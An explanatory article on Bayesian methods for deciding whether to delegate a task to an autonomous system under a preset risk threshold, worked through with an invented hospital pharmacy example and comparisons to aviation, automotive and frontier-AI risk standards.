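# Bayesian tests of whether to delegate a task to an autonomous system under a stated risk threshold

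## The delegation decision and the Bayesian tools it needs

A delegation decision settles whether an automated system may carry out a defined task, in defined conditions, without a person approving each action. Hospitals face such decisions about prescriptions, carmakers about driving, and software companies about programs that edit code on their own. The people deciding usually have the system's test results and a limit on the risk they will accept. A Bayesian test uses those results to calculate the probability that the risk is within the limit. The assessor starts with what there was reason to believe about the system before testing, then uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to update that belief with the results. The organization delegates the task if the resulting probability is high enough.

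### What the decision consists of

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how hand-offs to AI agents go wrong for their users, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also include the transfer of responsibility and accountability, within clear roles and boundaries, so delegating involves assessing risk. In practice, under either definition, someone stops approving actions one at a time and relies on rules instead. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions have long ratified rules rather than every individual act. In its scheme, an AI agent acts freely inside a permitted region, asks at the edge, and escalates or abstains outside it.

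To make the decision testable, someone has to write down the task, the conditions, the system, the person responsible and the threshold, which is the largest risk that person has said they will accept.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, argues that people deploy a configured system (a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards), while most evaluations report on the model alone. Srivastava also treats the decision as an authorization that a named authority gives for a limited period and with conditions attached, and this section uses "decision" in the same sense.

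The threshold has to be set before the results are known, since anyone can find a limit that a finished test record satisfies. Carmakers already work in this order under the automotive standard ISO 21448. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then turns it into a test target with pass and fail conditions, and only then evaluates the vehicle. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to AI developers, who must choose between paying for more tests and deploying with some failures undiscovered. Its method requires them to set a tolerance and an error level at the outset.

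A pilot in Utah shows why these definitions matter. In January 2026 the state began letting a system from the company Doctronic renew routine prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill in April, so Utah was collecting a test record and had not yet delegated anything in the sense used here. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in five months of that record, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, for the other 9%. The agreement rate doesn't determine whether a renewal that a physician would have held back for a blood test is a failure, because a *failure* is whatever the responsible person has defined in advance as counting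 against the threshold.

Failure also differs from harm, as Srivastava stresses. A safeguard may keep a failure from harming anyone, and harm can occur without a failure.

The main example from here on is an invented hospital that is considering a system to check pharmacy orders and release them to the wards without a pharmacist approving each one. The chief pharmacist is responsible. A failure is a dangerous release, such as a tenfold overdose, even if a nurse catches it at the bedside. The threshold is 1 dangerous release per 1,000 orders. Thresholds can also take other forms, such as a limit on expected harm. The system's unknown failure probability on one order is p, and the threshold value is p* = 0.001. The chief pharmacist requires 95% *posterior confidence*, meaning a probability of at least 95%, given everything known after testing, that p is at or below p*. The hospital runs 3,000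 representative test orders and finds no failures.

### Why a clean record leaves the question open

Zero failures in 3,000 does not establish that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, because the observed rate can differ from the underlying probability, especially in a short test. Another Utah agreement, between the Department of Commerce and the company Legion, illustrates this. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the system's decisions on the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly sampling follows. If physicians would dispute 3% of the system's decisions in the long run, the system still has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage, which allows at most four disputes in 250 requests.

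The same arithmetic applies to the pharmacy. If each order fails independently with probability p, the chance of 3,000 orders in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^3000.

| True failure probability | Chance of no failure in 3,000 orders |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 500 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.97% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97.0% |

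The record practically rules out a system that fails once in 100 orders. It barely distinguishes a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, because we would expect a clean run at either rate. A system with twice the failure rate the threshold allows could still have produced this record with some luck.

Medical researchers learned this lesson from drug trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide, warns that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. It gives a rough guide called the "rule of three", which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at about 3/n after n patients and no events. For 3,000 orders that is 0.001, exactly the pharmacy's threshold, which makes the example borderline.

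The strength of the evidence from a clean record depends on which failure rates the assessor wants to distinguish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety benchmark of 520 prompts and a model whose rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, so 520 clean answers barely help distinguish the two rates. With 3,000 clean answers the ratio falls to 0.22, which is substantial evidence but still short of proof.

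All these figures depend on p being the same for every order and on the outcomes being independent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make the same assumption about miles driven by autonomous vehicles. They acknowledge that it may not strictly hold, but defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical settings. The assumption would fail in the pharmacy if the 3,000 orders came from 100 patients with 30 near-identical orders each. The test would also be unrepresentative if the hospital drew every order from weekday mornings but meant to use the system at night.

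### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem needs two inputs. The *prior* is the probability the assessor gives each possible value of p before using the test results. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed record if a given value of p were true; the right-hand column of the table lists likelihoods. Multiplying the two for each value of p, and rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the update.

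For a simple first calculation, suppose the pharmacy system's failure probability can only be 1 in 10,000 (acceptable) or 1 in 500 (not acceptable), and that the chief pharmacist initially considers the two equally probable. The likelihoods of these values given the clean record are 0.741 and 0.0025. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.370 and 0.0012, so the posterior probability of the acceptable value is 0.370 / (0.370 + 0.0012), or 99.7%. This result assumes that no other failure probability is possible.

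In reality p could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The prior then becomes a density f(p), a curve whose area over any range is the probability that p falls in that range. Suppose n test orders produce k failures. The likelihood is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), one factor of p for each failure and one factor of 1 − p for each success. (A further factor counts the possible orderings of failures and successes, but it is the same for every p and cancels.) Bayes' theorem gives

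posterior density at p = p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f(p) / ∫ x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) f(x) dx,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Posterior confidence is the area under this curve from 0 up to p*.

For most priors a computer has to do the integral. One family of curves makes it easy, and *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, describes it as a frequent choice for pass-or-fail trials. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers that the assessor picks. Multiply that by the likelihood and the exponents simply add:

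p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) × p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = p^(a+k−1) (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1).

An assessor who starts with a Beta(a, b) prior on the failure probability and sees k failures in n trials ends with a Beta(a+k, b+n−k) posterior. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial update, and it only requires adding the failures to a and the successes to b. Choosing a and b is harder, and *Bayesian Statistics* finds no consistent practice among reliability studies.

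### The pharmacy result

The simplest choice is a = b = 1. Beta(1, 1) is the *uniform prior*, a flat line that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 alike. With no failures in n orders the posterior is Beta(1, n+1), whose density is (n+1)(1 − p)^n. The area under it from 0 to p* is

posterior confidence = 1 − (1 − p*)^(n+1).

For the pharmacy, that is 1 − 0.999^3001, or 95.0%. The system barely meets the requirement, since it needed at least 2,994 clean orders to pass. A single failure among the 3,000 would have made the posterior Beta(2, 3000) and cut the confidence to 80.1%.

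The hospital can also use the formula to calculate how much confidence it would lose if the test broke a rule. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software as the claim. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier had installed an update after the 2,000th order. Only 1,000 clean orders would then have tested the version the hospital proposes to use, and if the hospital counted those alone, its posterior confidence would be 63.3%.

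The uniform prior makes assumptions about p, although it seems to make none. It gives a probability of only 0.1% to p being at or below 1 in 1,000, and its mean is a failure rate of one order in two. Few hospitals would consider testing a system they believed to be that unreliable. The 3,000 clean orders raise the probability from 0.1% to 95.0%, so the data have a large effect, but a different prior could put the final probability well above or below the requirement.

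### Two meanings of 95% confidence

A classical analysis of the same 3,000 orders might also have reported "95% confidence". Classical statistics treats p as a fixed unknown number and assigns no probability to it. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 orders without a failure. At exactly 1 in 1,000, that chance is the 4.97% in the table, and it is lower for any worse system.

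*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a long-established practice in mechanical and electrical engineering, in which engineers calculate how many trials a system must complete without failure to support a reliability claim at a given confidence, then run those trials. Kaur gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and the same calculation gives 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

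That is one more than the Bayesian minimum of 2,994. The two differ because the classical error rate is (1 − p*)^n, while the posterior probability that p exceeds the threshold, under a uniform prior, is (1 − p*)^(n+1). Integrating (1 − p)^n raises the exponent by one. Zhao and colleagues found the same difference when they compared a uniform prior with the classical analysis in a RAND Corporation study of autonomous vehicles. The difference there was one mile, against a classical requirement of 275 million miles without a fatality.

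Yet, as Zhao and colleagues also stress, the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". Classical confidence describes how probable the record is given the failure probability, while Bayesian confidence describes how probable a failure probability is given the record. In the two-value pharmacy example, suppose the chief pharmacist now believes, from experience with earlier suppliers, that only 1 candidate system in 100 is acceptable. The classical figure stays the same, because an unacceptable system still has a 0.25% chance of a clean run. But the posterior probability that this system is acceptable drops from 99.7% to 75%. Unacceptable systems seldom pass, but there are so many of them that they make up a quarter of the systems that pass.

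The classical figure has the advantage of needing no prior, so a hospital and a supplier can agree on it even when they disagree about other things. But the chief pharmacist has to decide about this particular system, given its record. That decision depends on the probability that p is at or below p*, which can't be calculated without a prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion becomes seriously sensitive to the assessor's prior, and such results are normal for any system that would be considered for delegation.

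The assessor therefore starts well before applying the formula, by stating the threshold and comparing it with the benefit of delegating. The assessor then lists the behaviours the system might have and models how each could lead to harm. The next steps are to choose a prior, which includes searching for the least favourable one that the available knowledge permits, and to gather test evidence. The responsible person then decides whether to delegate. If the system gets the task, someone continues to check its actions and can take the authority back. The written verdict includes an account of how far it depends on its assumptions.

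## Stating the threshold of acceptable risk

Acceptable risk has to be stated as a number before test results can show whether a system meets it. Someone has to choose what counts as a failure, how much use to count failures over, and which rule turns the count into a decision. The hypothetical hospital set its limit at 1 dangerous release per 1,000 orders and required 95% posterior confidence. Other choices would have seemed just as sensible, and some would have reversed the verdict on the same 3,000 orders with no dangerous releases.

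### The unit of exposure

Every failure rate needs a *unit of exposure*, the amount of use over which the assessor counts failures, such as an order, a mile, a flight hour or a year. If a typical patient's stay involves 30 orders and the system fails independently on 1 order in 1,000, that patient has a 3.0% chance of at least one dangerous release. A hospital board that read "1 in 1,000" as the risk per patient would be accepting about thirty times the risk it intended. At this limit, a hospital with 2,000 orders a day would average two dangerous releases daily, while a clinic with 20 orders a day would average one about every 50 days.

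Converting a risk limit from one unit to another requires extra assumptions, such as an average speed. Zhao and colleagues use a figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, and at 60 miles per hour it is 6.5. A limit stated per hour is therefore easier to meet in slow traffic than on a motorway, if the risk per mile is the same.

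MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that aviation regulations limit the "average probability per flight hour" of a failure, which engineers get by averaging the failure's probability over all the flights in an aircraft's life and dividing by the average flight length. If a failure can only happen at landing and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per landing, its hourly figure is ten times as high for an aircraft that flies one-hour trips as for one that flies ten-hour trips, although a passenger faces the same risk on either flight.

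The order is a good unit for the pharmacy because each order gives the system one chance to fail, and the binomial model from the previous section counts those chances.

### Three rules for the same posterior

Once p has a unit, the assessor can compare its posterior with the threshold in several ways.

The *confidence rule* is the one the hospital chose. It permits delegation if

P(p ≤ p* | data) ≥ c,

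where c is the required posterior confidence. With a uniform prior and 3,000 clean orders the left side is 95.0%, so the system just passes at c = 95%.

The *mean rule* permits delegation if the average of p over the posterior is at or below the threshold:

E[p | data] ≤ p*.

With a Beta(a, b) prior and k failures in n orders, the posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). For the pharmacy, that is 1/3,002, or about 0.00033, a third of the threshold. The posterior mean is also the probability that the next order fails.

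The *predictive rule* looks at a stretch of future use. It permits delegation if the predictive probability of no failure in the next m uses is high enough:

P(no failure in m uses | data) = E[(1 − p)^m | data] ≥ q,

where q is the required probability. With a uniform prior and n clean orders, multiplying the posterior density (n+1)(1 − p)^n by (1 − p)^m and integrating from 0 to 1 gives (n+1)/(n+m+1). For the next 500 orders the result is 3,001/3,501, or 85.7%.

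The predictive rule doesn't use the threshold p*, so the chief pharmacist has to choose m and q instead. If she wanted a 90% chance of getting through 500 orders without a dangerous release, the system would fail, because it would have needed 4,499 clean test orders to pass. The same test record narrowly satisfies the confidence rule and easily satisfies the mean rule, which required only 998 clean orders.

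The rules can also rank two systems in opposite ways. For example, a rival supplier might offer the hospital a system with a possible installation fault. Before testing, the chief pharmacist gives a 65% probability to a sound installation, which fails on 1 order in 10,000, and 35% to a faulty one, which fails on 1 in 20. The rival system then completes 50 orders without a failure. The table compares it with the original system, and also shows the original with one failure in its record.

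| Test record and prior | Confidence that p ≤ 0.001 | Posterior mean of p | Chance of no failure in the next 500 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0 failures in 3,000, uniform prior | 95.0% | 0.00033 | 85.7% |
| Original: 1 failure in 3,000, uniform prior | 80.1% | 0.00067 | 73.5% |
| Rival: 0 failures in 50, two-value prior | 96.0% | 0.0021 | 91.3% |

The rival does better than the original system with a clean record on both confidence and the next 500 orders, yet its posterior mean is twice the threshold. After 50 clean orders, there is still a 4% probability that the rival's installation is faulty, with a failure rate of 1 in 20. The confidence rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on, so it treats a rate of 1 in 20 the same as 1 in 900. The predictive rule is nearly as insensitive to the size of p, because one failure is enough to break a clean run of 500 orders and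 further failures make no difference. The mean rule takes the size of each possible p into account, and the faulty installation contributes about 95% of the rival's mean. By contrast, one failure in the original system's record lowers the confidence below 95% but leaves the mean under the threshold.

The assessor should settle the rule before choosing the prior. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one rule isn't the least favourable for another, and that using the first rule's prior with the second makes the result too optimistic.

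### Matching the rule to the harm

For rare catastrophic harm, an average over many uses gives little assurance, since one event may kill many people and end the programme. The confidence rule suits this case because it limits the chance that a system given the task exceeds the risk threshold. The required confidence can rise with the stakes. For AI agents, *Toward a Science of Intent* sets a minimum probability that an action is properly authorized. This minimum never falls as severity increases, so a reversible formatting change needs less assurance than a medical recommendation.

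The confidence rule still has the weakness that let the rival system pass. Adding a second, looser limit with a higher required confidence fixes much of it. For example, the hospital might also require 99% confidence that p is at or below 1 in 500. The original system passes with 99.75% confidence, but the rival fails because there is a 4% chance that it fails on one order in twenty.

Repeated small harms add up, so what matters is how many of them to expect. If a failure were only a duplicate label that wastes a nurse's time, the hospital could multiply the posterior mean by its yearly volume. At 2,000 orders a day, a mean of 1/3,002 comes to about 243 duplicate labels a year. This multiplication works even if the failures come in clusters, as long as the average rate stays the same. (Whether 243 duplicate labels are worth the pharmacists' time saved is a question of benefit, which the next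 section takes up.)

The predictive rule fits a mission of fixed length in which any failure spoils the result and nobody can intervene partway through. A hospital that wanted the system to cover a holiday weekend of 500 orders, with no pharmacist on site, would care more about the 85.7% than the other two figures. This probability depends heavily on the length of the mission. Under a uniform prior, a system that has just completed 3,000 clean orders has only an even chance of completing another 3,001 without a failure.

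### Numbers from aviation and functional safety

The best-known threshold in safety engineering is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, written 10^-9 per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an objective of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. The calculation assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the overall limit equally among them gives 10^-9 per hour for each failure condition.

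Less severe failures get looser limits. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that the European aviation regulator's conditions for vertical take-off aircraft allow minor failures a probability of 10^-3 per flight hour, compared with 10^-9 for catastrophic failures in the category with the strictest rules. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has its own procedure for calculating the average probability per flight hour in its system safety guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*.

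The industrial functional-safety standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown valve, into four safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition uses one scale for functions that act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
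|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The pharmacy example shows how easy this table is to misread. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 looks like the border between levels 2 and 3, but a pharmacy that handles 2,000 orders a day belongs on the hourly scale. Its limit there is about 0.08 dangerous releases per hour, more than 8,000 times what even level 1 allows.

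In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggested limiting one person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It treated yearly risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. To apply these limits to a delegation, an assessor has to work out how often one person is exposed and how often a failure kills, which requires the kind of harm model described later.

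### Numbers from a comparison with people

Where no authority has published a figure for acceptable risk, an evaluator can derive one from a benchmark. Betschinske and colleagues describe how the automotive standard ISO 21448 does this and list its grounds for tolerating a risk. These include making the risk as low as reasonably possible, showing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, and matching a comparable system already in use.

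Their worked example is an emergency braking system that might brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. The manufacturer divides the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions for human drivers. The system must go at least that far between unintended braking events. Where the statistics are uncertain, the manufacturer uses the values that give the longest distance, and it can multiply the result by a safety factor. The comparison is strict because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision, but it is also generous because it credits the system with preventing some rear-end collisions that it can't prevent.

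The invented hospital could have reached its threshold the same way. Suppose an audit of 10,000 orders approved by pharmacists found 20 dangerous releases, a rate of 1 in 500. Dividing that rate by a safety factor of 2 gives the threshold of 1 in 1,000. An audit of that size leaves the true rate uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.1 per 1,000 orders, but the threshold is below the whole range.

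### Automated driving in 2026

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of technology. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport. The 10^-7 figure matches aviation's overall objective, but that objective counts accidents rather than fatalities, so a bus crash that kills ten people would count once by aviation's measure and ten times by the footnote's.

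The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March, left this arrangement unchanged and added rules for automated valet parking. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for parking features, which may drive no faster than 30 kilometres per hour.

A United Nations forum approved the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. The rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. UN News had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

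Manufacturers can largely decide how to express the standard of a competent driver as a number. An amendment to the draft guidance, listed on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the human driver as a general comparator. It directs manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and does not presume that any single approach is better.

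The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes holding automated vehicles to the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, judged by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. That makes sense, but the standard is hard to quantify. Crash statistics give a rate for all drivers together, so an assessor would have to estimate how many of the crashes and miles belong to careful drivers to get the threshold p* that a Bayesian test needs.

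### Proposals for frontier AI

Thresholds for the most capable general-purpose AI models are less quantitative. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that list which capabilities would trigger safeguards or a pause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds these thresholds largely qualitative. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" for someone building a biological weapon addresses the right risk, but developers can't enforce it consistently because nobody has defined how much uplift is meaningful.

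According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly base their thresholds on a model's capability, as a stand-in for risk, and don't state how probable or severe the harm may be. Many also rely on *marginal risk*, the change in risk a model causes relative to a baseline, but they choose different baselines.

OpenAI's framework comes closer to a quantity. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that the company uses this definition to classify capabilities and attaches no probability to it. The definition also lacks a unit of exposure. A 1-in-10,000 chance of such harm would be a very different risk per user request, per year or per model.

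*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to fill the gap for misuse by making *expected harm* the basic quantity. Its method divides each risk into representative scenarios, separates the harm expected without AI from the harm AI adds, and links benchmark scores to the parameters of the resulting risk model. A limit on expected harm works like the mean rule, with each failure weighted by its severity. The paper concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support a number.

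### When the threshold is too low to test

Some of these thresholds are too strict for any test to verify. To show a catastrophic failure rate of 10^-9 per hour with 95% posterior confidence from a uniform prior, an assessor would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous operation. The threshold in the European footnote is less strict, but a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would still need nearly seven years without a death to show that it had been met.

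One reply is to use more prior knowledge. The classical requirement of 275 million miles applies to showing that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who already has 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million, even under the least favourable prior that fits this belief. With 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. The assessor must justify the 90% confidence with other evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Under this approach, no number of clean miles can support a claim of more than a hundredfold improvement.

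Another option is to set the threshold on a more frequent event that comes before the harm, as the hospital did when it counted dangerous releases instead of injured patients. This works only if the link between the event and the harm is stable. Zhao and colleagues warn against using "disengagements", the moments when a human safety driver takes over from an automated car. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves, so the count can fall without the car becoming safer.

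Delegating in short stretches also helps, because a shorter stretch needs less evidence to justify it. After its 3,000 clean orders, the pharmacy system has a 90% chance of handling the next 333 without a failure. The hospital could delegate that many and then recalculate. Zhao and colleagues plan to extend their method to accident-free operation over finite periods because they think this would better support a gradual introduction of automated vehicles. Risk still accumulates across renewals, however. A hospital that renews the arrangement thirty times has taken on the risk of about 10,000 orders, and it should state a limit for that total as well.

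If none of these routes provides enough evidence, the tests haven't justified delegation at that threshold. The number of dangerous releases a hospital's patients should accept doesn't depend on how much testing the hospital can afford, so the responsible person has no grounds for raising the limit just to match what the tests can show.

### When the threshold moves after the results

Imagine that the original pharmacy system had failed once in its 3,000 orders, so that its 80.1% confidence fell short of the hospital's rule. Someone who wanted it to pass would have several ways to get there:

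- Raise the limit to 1 in 600, and the confidence becomes 96.0%.
- Decide that a release caught by a nurse was never a failure. The record is clean again, at 95.0%.
- Switch to the mean rule, under which 0.00067 is within the limit.
- Count doses instead of orders. At three doses per order, with one dangerous dose among 9,000, the confidence is 99.9%.

A vague threshold is easy to meet because each change sounds reasonable by itself. Together, the changes allow one failure. Under the original rule, a system that fails on 1 order in 500 has a 0.25% chance of passing. If the hospital always finds a way to excuse a single failure, that chance rises to 1.7%. For a system exactly at the threshold, it rises from 5.0% to 19.9%.

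Choosing the threshold after seeing the results doesn't change the posterior, which depends on the prior and the data. The probability that p is below 1 in 600 is 96.0% either way. But the threshold was supposed to record how much risk the chief pharmacist would accept, and a limit picked to fit the results doesn't record that. Publishing the whole posterior is a useful safeguard, because a patient group or regulator can then read off the confidence at its own threshold. This doesn't help against the nurse argument, because reclassifying a failure changes the data.

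It also matters who sets the threshold. The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft European rules because they let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. It wanted authorities to set acceptable safety levels. The valet parking rules show that the law can assign at least the pass and fail criteria to an authority. But manufacturers usually know far more than authorities about how their systems fail, and an authority that sets a threshold too early may choose the wrong one. A manufacturer could propose the threshold and an authority approve it, provided both do so before the test begins.

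The hospital can legitimately change its definition after seeing the results in some cases. For example, it might learn from a toxicology report that a twofold overdose of a certain drug can kill, when its definition had left that overdose out. It should then correct the definition, record the reason and the date, and report the verdict under both versions. If the change would turn a fail into a pass, the hospital should also run a fresh test with the new definition, since the old results helped shape it.

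## When a threshold test and a comparison of expected benefit disagree

A system can fail a threshold test and still be safer, on the available evidence, than the people who do the job now. A threshold test compares the system's risk with a fixed limit. An expected-benefit comparison looks at whether the average outcome of delegating is better than that of the best alternative.

Suppose the hypothetical hospital had stopped its test after 1,000 clean orders. With a uniform prior, posterior confidence that p is at or below 0.001 would be 63.3%, far short of the required 95%, so under the threshold test the hospital would keep its pharmacists on the task. But the posterior mean of p would be 1/1,002, or about 0.0010, and the hospital's audit estimated its pharmacists' rate at 0.002. At 2,000 orders a day, the chief pharmacist should expect about two dangerous releases a day from the system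 and four from her staff.

The system also has a 13.5% probability of being worse than the pharmacists. It is still better on average, because it is probably a good deal better than they are and very unlikely to be many times worse.

### What the comparison counts

Let h be the pharmacists' failure rate, H the cost of one failure and c the cost of having a pharmacist check one order, with both costs in the same unit. Delegating has the lower expected cost if

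E[p | data] × H ≤ h × H + c, or equivalently E[p | data] ≤ h + c/H.

For small harms, the last term dominates. If each of the 243 duplicate labels a year from the earlier example wastes ten minutes of a nurse's time, the yearly total is about 40 hours. If a pharmacist's check takes one minute, delegation saves about 12,000 hours a year, so the labels barely affect the comparison. For a dangerous release, H is so large that c/H is close to zero, and the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the system's posterior mean is below the pharmacists' rate.

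This resembles the mean rule, except that the limit is whatever the alternative achieves instead of a chosen p*. It needs far less evidence than the hospital's threshold test:

| Requirement | Clean orders needed, uniform prior |
|---|---|
| Expected failure rate no higher than the pharmacists' 0.002 | 498 |
| 95% confidence that p ≤ 0.002 | 1,496 |
| 95% confidence that p ≤ 0.001 | 2,994 |

Asking for 95% confidence instead of a favourable average triples the requirement, and setting the limit at half the pharmacists' rate then doubles it. Anyone who objects to the hospital's verdict should therefore say which choice they dispute.

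The tests can also disagree in the other direction. The rival system with the possible installation fault passed the confidence rule, but its posterior mean of 0.0021 is slightly above the pharmacists' rate, so delegating to it would add expected harm.

### Total trust

The pharmacy comparison treats the system as a device that fails at some rate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account, in which a person (the *principal*) considers handing decisions to an *agent* that has its own beliefs and goals. The principal is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which options and problems it has access to (its *reach*). She delegates if she expects a better result, by her own values, than if she decided herself.

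They start with an agent that shares the principal's values and faces the same problems, so only its beliefs are in doubt. Their example has two states, a and b, and the principal gives each a probability of 0.5. The agent gives the true state a probability of 0.8 when it is a and 0.9 when it is b. For the pharmacy, we can read a as "this order is safe" and b as "this order is dangerous". Releasing the order is worth 1 if it is safe and −1 if it is dangerous, and holding it is worth the reverse.

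| True state | Agent's expected payoff from releasing | Agent's expected payoff from holding | Agent's choice | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (safe) | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Release | 1 |
| b (dangerous) | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Hold | 1 |

If the principal doesn't delegate, her expected payoff is 0 whichever option she chooses. If she delegates, her payoff is always 1, even though the agent assigns a probability of only 0.8 to the correct state each time. If the agent instead assigned 0.8 to the wrong state each time, her payoff from delegating would always be −1.

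When would she hand over every possible decision, and not just this one? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, answer with a condition called *total trust*. Take any quantity X and any number t. If the principal learned that the agent's estimate of X was at least t, her own estimate would have to be at least t as well:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for all X and t,

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E(X) is the agent's estimate, whatever it turns out to be. They prove that she totally trusts an agent with her values if and only if she would be willing to delegate every decision to it.

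An example shows one half of the proof. Suppose the chief pharmacist thinks that orders the system rates as at least 99% likely to be safe are only 97% likely to be. The system must choose between a ticket worth 1 if the order is safe and a sure payment of just under 0.99. It takes the ticket whenever its estimate is 99% or more, but she expects the ticket to be worth only 0.97 in those cases. She would do better to take the payment every time, so she shouldn't delegate this decision. The other half of the proof shows that without such a gap between the system's estimates and hers, there is no decision she shouldn't delegate.

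A principal can totally trust an agent without adopting its probabilities. In the two-state example, a principal who hears the agent say 0.8 becomes certain that the order is safe. But total trust is a demanding condition, and a good accuracy score doesn't guarantee it. Dorst and colleagues describe a person who expects an adviser's probability for every proposition to be at least as accurate as her own, measured by the squared gap between the probability and the truth. Yet if she learned that the adviser was 90% sure of a particular outcome, she would be only 80% sure of it herself. If a ticket that pays 1 on that outcome cost 0.85, the adviser would buy it, and she would expect the purchase to lose 0.05.

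### When the agent's values differ

Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent whose goals may differ from the principal's. They prove that the principal is willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares all the strict preferences between acts that she has once she knows its beliefs and values. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions include any splice of two acts (one act if some event happens, the other if it doesn't).

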